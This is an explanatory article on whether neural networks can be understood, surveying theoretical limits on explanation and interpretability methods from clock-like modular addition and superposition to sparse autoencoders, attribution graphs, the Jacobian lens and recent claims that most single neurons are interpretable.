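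The theorem is sound but follows almost directly from the definition, and a single disagreement between an explanation and the network is enough to satisfy it. AlexNet's possible inputs include every pattern of coloured static that fits in a 224-by-224 square. An explanation that was right about all photographs and wrong about one pattern of static would satisfy the theorem and still be very successful. Rao's framework lets people choose how much error to accept, and he adds in the abstract that explaining a model's behaviour in one region of its inputs can be much simpler than explaining all of it.

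Random functions are a harder case. Suppose a function has 20 yes-or-no inputs and a coin toss decides each of its 1,048,576 outputs. Rao states that, for nearly all large functions of this kind, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs must get at least a quarter of them wrong. This is too strong, since a program could store nine-tenths of the table, output "no" for the rest and be wrong only about 5% of the time. But his calculation supports the claim for explanations up to roughly 18% of the table's length, so some functions have no short explanation that is even approximately right. A network that does well on new examples can't have learned a function like that, because the outputs in its training data would contain no information about the others.

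Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how hard something is for people to understand. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. In principle, a program containing the rules, the training code and a seed for the random numbers would regenerate all of AlphaZero's weights, so AlphaZero has a short description in Rao's sense. But a chess player could study that program for years without learning why AlphaZero sacrificed a bishop. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which treats shorter descriptions as better explanations, concedes that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing capacity and so model humans poorly.

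The most ambitious recent theorem is in Suzuki and Wang's *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026). They conclude that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can interpret, and an explanation completely faithful to the system's behaviour. They use length as a stand-in for interpretability, on the grounds that people can't read or remember a very long explanation. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is:

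uncertainty the AI leaves about the right output + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ information needed to produce the right output from the input

Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation of an AI can compute its predictions and use them to encode the right output compactly. The explanation and the code together specify the output, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest specification. Suppose a chatbot's ideal reply takes 10,000 bits to specify, and encoding it with the chatbot's predictions takes 4,000. The explanation must then be at least about 6,000 bits long. At 8 bits per character, that is 750 characters, or less than half a page.

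Half a page is easy to read. The right-hand side of the inequality can never be much larger than the output, because an output can always be specified by writing it out. AlexNet's output can be treated as one of 1,000 labels, which takes only ten bits to specify, so the inequality hardly restricts explanations of AlexNet. It is much weaker than Suzuki and Wang's verbal conclusion. Their advice to give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts that matter for the application is still sensible, and people who follow it can understand a network without explaining it exactly.

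In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculate a guaranteed limit on how far off one kind of explanation can be. The explanation is a replacement network, trained to imitate part of a language model in a more readable form. Ladner and Althoff take a sentence, define a region that contains the versions made by swapping in synonyms, and prove that within this region the replacement never differs from the original part by more than a certain amount. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the proven limits were larger in later layers, arguably too large for a meaningful interpretation. When they retrained the replacement at one layer with this test in mind, the limit there fell by about 90%. They can't yet carry the calculation through a whole language model.

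### Questions that are hard for computers

Even if a network has a short, accurate explanation, somebody has to find it. Barceló and colleagues studied how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a single output of a model. They compared decision trees, single neurons and networks with several layers, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows only moderately (polynomially) with the model's size.

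| Question about an output | Decision tree | Single neuron | Layered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | co-NP-complete |
| Do any k of the inputs guarantee it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

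Every label except "fast" means that no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. A hundred yes-or-no inputs have 2^100 possible combinations, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

A single neuron avoids this because its inputs don't interact. To reverse the festival neuron's decision with as few changes as possible, one starts with the input that has the most influence. In a layered network, changing one input can alter the effect of another. Barceló and colleagues show that such networks can imitate any logic circuit. For example, a neuron of AlexNet's type can compute the logical operation AND. If it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of 1, and subtracts 1 from their sum, it outputs 1 when both inputs are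 1 and 0 otherwise. Enough neurons of this type can encode a logic puzzle in a network, so questions about networks are at least as hard as the puzzles.

A hardness result of this kind is about the worst case. It means that no fast method works on every network, assuming the standard beliefs about these problems are right, but the networks where a method fails may be ones that somebody built to contain a puzzle. Engineers regularly solve NP-complete problems with thousands of variables when they check chip designs, because real designs have structure that the worst cases lack. Trained networks may have such structure too. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases among the limitations of their work. The theorems don't establish whether trained networks are hard to understand, and nobody has shown that they are easy.

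Small changes to a question can also make it manageable. With 100 inputs and at most three changes, a computer can try all 166,750 combinations almost instantly for a small network. Barceló and colleagues prove, under a less familiar assumption, that the question about changing inputs is easier for networks with 6 layers than for those with 36, when the weights have few digits. That fits the common belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret, though 6 and 36 layers are far apart.

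The results of Barceló and colleagues are also evidence against treating computational hardness as a measure of opacity. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision trees, which people usually consider readable, and counting is hard even for a single neuron. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one.

A network can be easy to understand even when some questions about it are hard to answer. Suppose an engineer builds one that scrambles its input with a standard cryptographic function and outputs 1 only if the result matches a chosen value. The engineer can explain the whole procedure in two sentences, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a 1. That difficulty doesn't make the network inscrutable. It has what Creel calls functional transparency, because people know which algorithm it carries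 out.

Other results concern circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Many hopes for interpreting networks depend on the idea that networks may produce their abilities through small circuits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) call this the circuit hypothesis in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten. Testing them all at a billion sets a second would take more than eight million years, and real circuits may have more than ten neurons. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many circuit-finding problems are intractable in the worst case, and that some more modest ones are not.

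Finding the smallest circuit is particularly demanding. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) distinguishes a minimum circuit, the smallest that can show the same behaviour as the whole, from a minimal one. To look for a minimal circuit, a researcher can remove the neurons one at a time and put each back if the behaviour changes. For 1,000 neurons, one pass takes 1,000 tests. The result may be larger than the smallest possible circuit, but it leaves out many parts that don't matter. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives algorithms with this weaker kind of guarantee.

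Each test can still take a lot of computation if the behaviour has to stay the same for every possible input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists several co-NP-complete questions about whether a property holds for all inputs. Researchers usually check a sample of inputs instead, which is faster, but a circuit that matches the network on the sample may differ from it on other inputs.

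### Conjectures on the other side

Optimists have no proof either. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call their position the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, that is, perform well on examples outside their training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this conjecture is true.

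They start from the idea that structure makes things compressible. For example, one equation and a few starting values can reproduce every position of an ideal pendulum. Training data reflects regularities in the world, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns them. A network trained on randomised data may memorise the examples but has nothing general to learn. If so, whatever lets a network generalise should have a shorter description than a list of its answers.

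This partly answers Lillicrap and Kording, whose balloon facts are the kind of thing a network has to memorise. But the conjecture also assumes that people can understand a concise description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise the difference, and point out that a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original. They also require an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, which rules out a plausible story that happens to predict the answers. The field needs the principle, but that isn't evidence for it, since the field could fail.

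*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes one example, a network that judged the depth of objects from pairs of images, one for each eye. To do this, it had to match the points in the two images that came from the same point in the scene. Its developers traced the weights and found that it relied mainly on negative weights to suppress wrong matches, rather than on positive weights to find right ones. The strategy surprised them, but it is simple enough to explain in a sentence. However, the task was narrow, and one success is little evidence that people could understand a network that writes essays.

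The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has proposed a more precise conjecture. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when an outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Eric Neyman turned this into a statement about computation in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

His version concerns reversible logic circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. A circuit with 30 bits of input and 30 of output has about a million inputs (2^20) that end in ten zeros. If the circuit is random, each of these has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 should do so. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did. Neyman conjectures that every circuit with no such outputs has a fairly short piece of supporting evidence that a fast program can check, while for 99% of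 random circuits the program would reject any evidence.

If the conjecture is true and something similar holds for neural networks, a network's surprising regularities have reasons that a computer can check. People might still be unable to read those reasons, and the conjecture does not provide a way to find them. The conjecture would be hard to refute, because a refutation would also prove that P differs from NP, which mathematicians have been trying to do for decades.

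*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is optimistic, as its title shows, but it describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely a qualitative science that relies on human judgement. It also notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". A proof that nobody can describe certain networks would need such a definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the incompleteness of current explanations and the difficulty of extending them to large models "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". That is a reasonable reading of the theorems so far, though the reviewers have no proof that fundamental barriers don't exist.

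### Concepts that people lack

A network's algorithm could be short and still rely on concepts that nobody has. Yampolskiy compares the gap between a superintelligent system and an adult to the gap between an adult and a small child, and suggests that people could not grasp any concept that required an IQ above about 250. He offers no evidence that concepts require a minimum IQ, and a child who can't follow an explanation today may follow it after being taught more.

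Chess is a good test of this because AlphaZero plays better than any person and did not learn from human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), looked for patterns in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from weaker ones. They kept patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker network could learn from examples. They then picked positions to illustrate each pattern.

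Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions unaided, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, though by very different amounts. With only four players, practice or an easier set of positions could explain some of the improvement.

The study is still evidence against the idea that people can't learn a machine's concepts simply because no person came up with them. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues had discarded those that the weaker network failed to learn. The grandmasters learned from examples, as AlphaZero had, and received no definitions, so a player could get better at finding such moves without being able to explain them.

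## How do researchers read what happens inside a network?

The grandmasters learned to find moves like AlphaZero's, but nobody wrote down the procedure AlphaZero uses to find them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures. They look inside a trained network for the features it represents and the steps that connect them, then change something inside the network to check their interpretation. One of their most complete accounts describes a tiny network that only adds numbers.

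### Addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because the count starts again after 12. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37.

The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it had only one layer and 512 neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. To get unseen pairs right, the network must have learned some general procedure, which Nanda and colleagues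 worked out.

The procedure turns numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, nine o'clock is a turn of 270° from the top, and five hours is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full circle plus 60°, or two o'clock. Adding angles therefore handles the restart automatically. The network uses five clocks whose hands move at different speeds. On a clock of frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves the hand by k/113 of a full circle. The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so each step on the first clock is about 45°.

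To add a and b, the network goes through four steps, where w stands for 2πk/113:

1. It looks up the sine and cosine of each number's angle on each clock: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them into the angle of the sum, using a formula from school trigonometry, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c from 0 to 112, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 when c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
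4. It adds up each answer's scores from the five clocks, and the answer with the highest total wins.

A single clock would score the right answer only slightly above some wrong answers. On the clock of frequency 14, eight steps make almost exactly one full circle, so an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. On the clock of frequency 35, that wrong answer scores −0.99 because the hand points almost the opposite way. If all five clocks count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

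Nanda and colleagues noticed the clocks because activations throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased. They then tested the account by interfering with the network. A simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation for 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's error much larger. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, which shows that the network did not depend on anything the account left out.

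Knowing the procedure also let Nanda and colleagues explain the grokking. They measured how much of the network's performance came from the clocks at each stage of training. The clocks developed gradually between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while performance on unseen pairs barely changed. Performance then improved suddenly as a training rule that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers. Someone who watched only the accuracy would have thought the network learned to add all at once.

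This is close to what Creel calls functional transparency, and a reader could carry out the four steps with a calculator. But working them out took a lot of manual work, on a network with one simple task whose mathematics people already understood. The explanation also applies only to this network and others like it, not to every network that does the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes how Zhong and colleagues, who named the clock procedure, found networks that add by a different method, which they called "pizza", and networks that run several methods in parallel. In Bornstein's terms, this favours an *Origin* over a *Principia*, because an engineer cannot tell from the task alone which method a particular network has learned.

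Networks trained to multiply seemed harder to read, because earlier researchers had found that they used nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the researchers' mathematical tool, which suits addition but not multiplication. With a tool made for multiplication, a network trained to multiply modulo 113 again shows only a few frequencies. The network converts multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power (2 + 3 = 5), which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. So experts may fail to read a network because they are using the wrong mathematics.

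### A neuron for cats and cars

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, an essay about InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google had built in 2014. They began by finding out what single neurons responded to. For each neuron, they collected the photographs that activated it most and generated pictures by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the neuron's activation. Some neurons responded to curves at a particular angle, others to fur, wheels or dogs' heads.

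Once researchers had named the neurons in two neighbouring layers, they could read the weights between them. One neuron that responded to cars had strong connections from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels, with weights that varied by position. Windows raised its activation in the upper part of the image and reduced it in the lower part, while wheels did the reverse. This circuit shows how the neuron detects cars as well as what it responds to, and a reader can check it against what cars look like.

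Other neurons were much harder to interpret. One responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The fronts of cars have little in common with the legs of cats, so the neuron can't be explained as a detector of a shared feature. It also makes the method less reliable, because a large weight leading out of it could relate to cats or to cars, and the weight's value doesn't show which. Even the car neuron, which was easier to interpret, passed its information to a later layer where it was spread over many neurons that mostly responded to dogs.

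### Five features in two dimensions

*Zoom In* had suggested that networks might mix features in this way to save space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic developed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* and showed that it could happen. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, which is a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. Since there are more directions than neurons, each neuron takes part in several.

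Their experiment used artificial features, so they knew in advance what the network had to represent. In one version the network received the strengths of five features, squeezed them into two numbers and tried to reconstruct the original five:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of five strengths, h is the pair of numbers, and x′ is the reconstruction. The matrix W assigns each feature an arrow in a plane. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, gives a reading of how far h points along each arrow. Then b adds an adjustment to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative results with 0, as AlexNet's neurons do.

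A plane has room for only two arrows at right angles. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones and discarded the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Suppose each arrow in the pentagon has a length of 1 and only the first feature is present, at full strength. The reading along its own arrow is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring arrows are 0.31, and those along the two far arrows are −0.81. If b subtracts 0.31 from each reading and ReLU sets negative results to 0, the first feature's reading becomes 0.69 and the others become 0. The reconstruction has the right feature but is too weak, which slightly longer arrows would fix.

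If the first and third features are both present, their arrows largely cancel out because they point in such different directions, and what remains points along the second arrow. The same calculation gives 0.31 for the second feature, which is absent, and 0 for the two that are present. So the network gets certain combinations wrong, but these seldom occur. If each of the five features is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 8% of cases. Elhage and colleagues call this problem interference, and it does little harm when features are rare.

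The pentagon would also explain neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars. If the two numbers in h were the values of two neurons, and the first arrow pointed along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's value would rise for three of the five features and fall for the other two. Someone studying that neuron alone would find no sensible way to describe it. Larger networks can fit far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

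Elhage and colleagues proved that superposition can occur in a small network trained on data they had designed, but they warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Other researchers have since challenged the hypothesis, as the 2026 evidence on single neurons will show. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. A simple example is the addition network, where each clock needs both a sine and a cosine.

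### Sparse autoencoders

If networks store features as directions, researchers have to find the directions, and in a real network nobody knows them in advance. From 2023 several groups tried to find them in language models with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations from one place in the original network and rewrites them as a sum of a few features from a long list. In a common version its equations are:

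f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The input x is a list of activations, perhaps a few thousand numbers. The first line turns it into f, a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them 0. The second line rebuilds the activations from f as x̂. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Training adjusts both matrices to minimize the loss over millions of examples.

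The first term of the loss, the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, penalises inaccuracy. The second, the total strength of all the features, penalises using many of them. As in Søgaard's formula for a smaller stand-in, λ sets how much accuracy to give up for brevity. Training could shrink the second term without using fewer features, by making every direction very long and every strength very small, so researchers also restrict the directions' lengths or include them in the penalty.

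In the pentagon, an activation that lies exactly along the second arrow can be the second feature at strength 1, or the first and third features together at about 1.62 each. Both descriptions rebuild the activation perfectly, so the first term is the same for both. The second term favours the single feature, because its total strength is 1 rather than 3.24. That is usually the right choice, because features are rare. But when the first and third features are both present, the sparse autoencoder wrongly picks the second, which is the same mistake the network makes in Elhage and colleagues' experiment.

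After training, the features are only numbered directions. To name one, a researcher reads the passages of text where the feature is strongest and looks for what they have in common, or asks another language model to do so. The name is a guess that someone still has to test.

In May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest sparse autoencoder had about 34 million features. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This intervention is better evidence that the feature represents the bridge than the pattern of activity is, because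 a feature that merely correlated with the bridge would be unlikely to change the model's answers in that way.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to identify concepts that a model represents at a given point in a text, such as a bridge. But it doesn't show how the model arrived at those representations or what it then did with them.

### Tracing one answer

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a way to connect features into the steps of a computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

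In each layer of a transformer, a component called attention moves information between words, and another, made of ordinary neurons, processes the information at each word. The researchers first train a replacement for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the neurons' output from their input instead of reproducing its own input. A feature in it can also contribute directly to several later layers, which shortens the chains that a researcher has to follow.

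The researchers then run a single prompt through the model. They keep the attention patterns as they were on that prompt and add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's. With these held fixed, one feature's contribution to another is its strength multiplied by the connecting weight, and the contributions add up. For example, a feature with a strength of 2 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the next feature. To make an attribution graph, the researchers draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows, remove those that hardly affect the answer, and group similar features together.

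One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", which it could have done just by learning that Dallas and Austin often appear together. The graph showed an intermediate step, in which features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A weaker route led directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model also used the association.

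The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. They suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, while the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas step had been irrelevant, replacing it would have left the answer unchanged or turned it into nonsense. The later steps processed the California features as they had processed the Texas ones.

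An attribution graph explains only one answer, and the paths researchers manage to trace may be the easy ones, so Creel's objection applies here too. Each correction is also a gap in the explanation, because it marks a place where the replacement failed to match the model. Ladner and Althoff calculated limits on similar errors.

### The Jacobian lens

Training a large dictionary of features takes a lot of compute, and every feature still needs a name. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which avoids both problems by using the words in the model's vocabulary as names.

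A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, meaning each word or piece of a word. Each layer adds to these numbers, and after the last layer a fixed matrix converts them into a score for each possible next token. An older method, the logit lens, applies that matrix to the list from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works near the end of a model but gives mostly nonsense in earlier layers, where the same information is arranged differently.

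Gurnee and colleagues instead estimate what the remaining layers usually do. They make a tiny change to a number in the list at one layer and calculate how much each number in the last layer's list changes as a result, for the same token and for later ones. If an increase of 0.01 raises a final number by 0.02, the effect is 2. A matrix of all such effects is called a Jacobian. They average the matrices over many positions in 1,000 pieces of text, and then use the average to read any activation at that layer:

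J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

scores = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

In the second line, h is the activation, the list of numbers the researcher wants to read. J converts it into the form it would typically take at the end of the network, norm rescales it, and U is the model's final matrix. Softmax turns the results into positive scores that add up to 1. This gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging across texts captures what the activation does in general, rather than an effect that depends on what one text is about.

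Researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it produced "8". In the model's middle layers, the lens listed "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When another model, Opus 4.5, was given the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens listed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, the order in which a person would work them out.

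As with Texas, the test is to change the intermediate step. Each word has a direction in the activations, so Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activation pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed to "6". They repeated the swap on 50 questions with a known intermediate step, and Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new step 70% of the time.

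The direction for "spider" might partly encode "8", in which case the swap could have changed the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers, at different layers. Swapping the intermediate step worked at layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed "8".

Replacing "France" with "China" also worked across different questions, changing the capital, language and continent that the model gave. This is good evidence that many parts of the model use the same representation. However, only 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers gave the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Country swaps were the most reliable, and number swaps did poorly.

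Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be formed by combining a few of these word directions. They compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing happens separately, and a small part becomes available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

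Their best evidence for the comparison is an experiment with passages of Spanish text. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's J-space. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Both tasks depend on the passage's language, but only the first went through the J-space. The same was true across eight passages.

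Ablation showed a similar division on a larger scale. At each token, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions from a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 got almost every question with an intermediate step wrong, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. It also coped better with school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

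Gurnee and colleagues describe the unaffected tasks as "automatic". They admit that it isn't always obvious beforehand which tasks these will be, and suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that is independent of the J-space. The claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would then be true by definition and wouldn't be a finding about the model. The Spanish experiment avoids this problem because it compares two uses of the same information.

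The lens shows which concepts a model is using at a given moment, in words that need no further labelling, but it shows much less about how the model uses them. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related, and concepts without a one-token name may appear in pieces or not at all. The researchers cannot make sense of some lists, including most of those from roughly the first third of the layers. The J-space also accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, so the lens misses most of their content. Gurnee and colleagues also do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

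Other researchers have already revised the method. The R-lens changes the rule for calculating how influence passes back through the layers, to improve the readings from early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another version, the J++ lens. The original average gives every position in the text equal weight, although some positions contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which in practice mainly discard the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it in place of the original.

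In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either of the earlier lenses. They present this as an informal, preliminary result. The J++ lens also filters out some words as spurious, so its lists are cleaner partly because someone decided which words to exclude.

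## Do single neurons have meanings people can state?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because many researchers had given up on reading neurons one at a time. Nick Cammarata, who had helped persuade them to give up, argued in an essay published on 15 October 2026 that they had misread the evidence. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that described the neuron for cats and cars. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

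In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata claims that people can now understand most neurons in modern models. If he is right, researchers can study a network through its own parts, without training a second network to untangle it. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

### The cat and car neuron again

*Zoom In* presented this neuron as a mixture of unrelated things. Cammarata had looked hundreds of times at the pictures that activate it. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter thezvi, Cammarata recalls finally spending a few seconds wondering what single thing they might all show, and deciding it was a V shape. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

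These extra cases are the best evidence for the new reading. Anyone can find something that cats and cars share after seeing both, but the V shape also fits pictures that contain neither. It is harder to see how the V shape fits the cats' legs that *Zoom In* reported. The neuron still helps the network detect cats and cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make this clear.

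The other famous piece of evidence was a circuit in which a car neuron seemed to pass its information to later neurons that mostly responded to dogs. Chris Olah and Cammarata took this as a case of superposition. If they were right, some later part of the network should recover "car" from that combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no part does. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no second published example. This removes a well-known example of superposition, but Elhage and colleagues' experiments still show that small networks can use it.

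Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and during training comes to detect others, each related to something it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last would seem unrelated to someone who examined only the finished neuron, but following its training would show that "diy" connects them.

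Under superposition, a network combines features in a neuron because they seldom occur together, so knowing one feature reveals almost nothing about the others, whereas under recursive generalization each feature is added for a reason that researchers can look for. But a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so recursive generalization needs evidence from training, as with "iy". Cammarata says the idea has held up everywhere he has looked.

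Cammarata's most persuasive experiment concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier that contains the cat and car neuron. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which Cammarata blames on its architecture (how its parts are arranged) and the weak tools of the time. He retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. When he kept the original architecture, even the least interpretable neurons he could find responded to related concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

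Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were the usual response to a shortage of neurons, neurons in the smaller versions should have mixed more unrelated things together. This is good evidence about InceptionV1, but language models handle a much wider range of material, so Cammarata needed separate evidence for them.

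### Ninety per cent of poles

That evidence is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% do things that nobody yet understands.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. AlexNet's neurons have only a positive pole, because they never output less than 0. Qwen3's neurons have both. Each one computes two weighted sums, passes the first through a function that leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards 0, and multiplies the result by the second sum. If the function returns 3 and the second sum is 2, the activation is 6. If the second sum is −2 instead, the activation is −6. Each neuron also has a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the numbers the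 model keeps for the current token. An activation of 6 therefore adds six times the vector, and an activation of −6 subtracts the same amount.

Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes a network look easier to interpret than counting whole neurons. A neuron that fired positively for cats and negatively for cars would count as two poles with one meaning each. If 90% of poles have one main meaning and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles meet that standard in only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and many of those neurons would have two different meanings.

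Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure because it depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tool also reported some unrelated functions for this neuron, but often the neuron was detecting that "boat" would come next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. In another model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on apparently random strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found "pr" words.

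News reports compared the 90% with a much lower figure from 2023. That year, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They tested how well a model could predict a neuron's activations from its description alone. By their most generous measure, they could interpret 1.7% of the neurons, or about 5,200.

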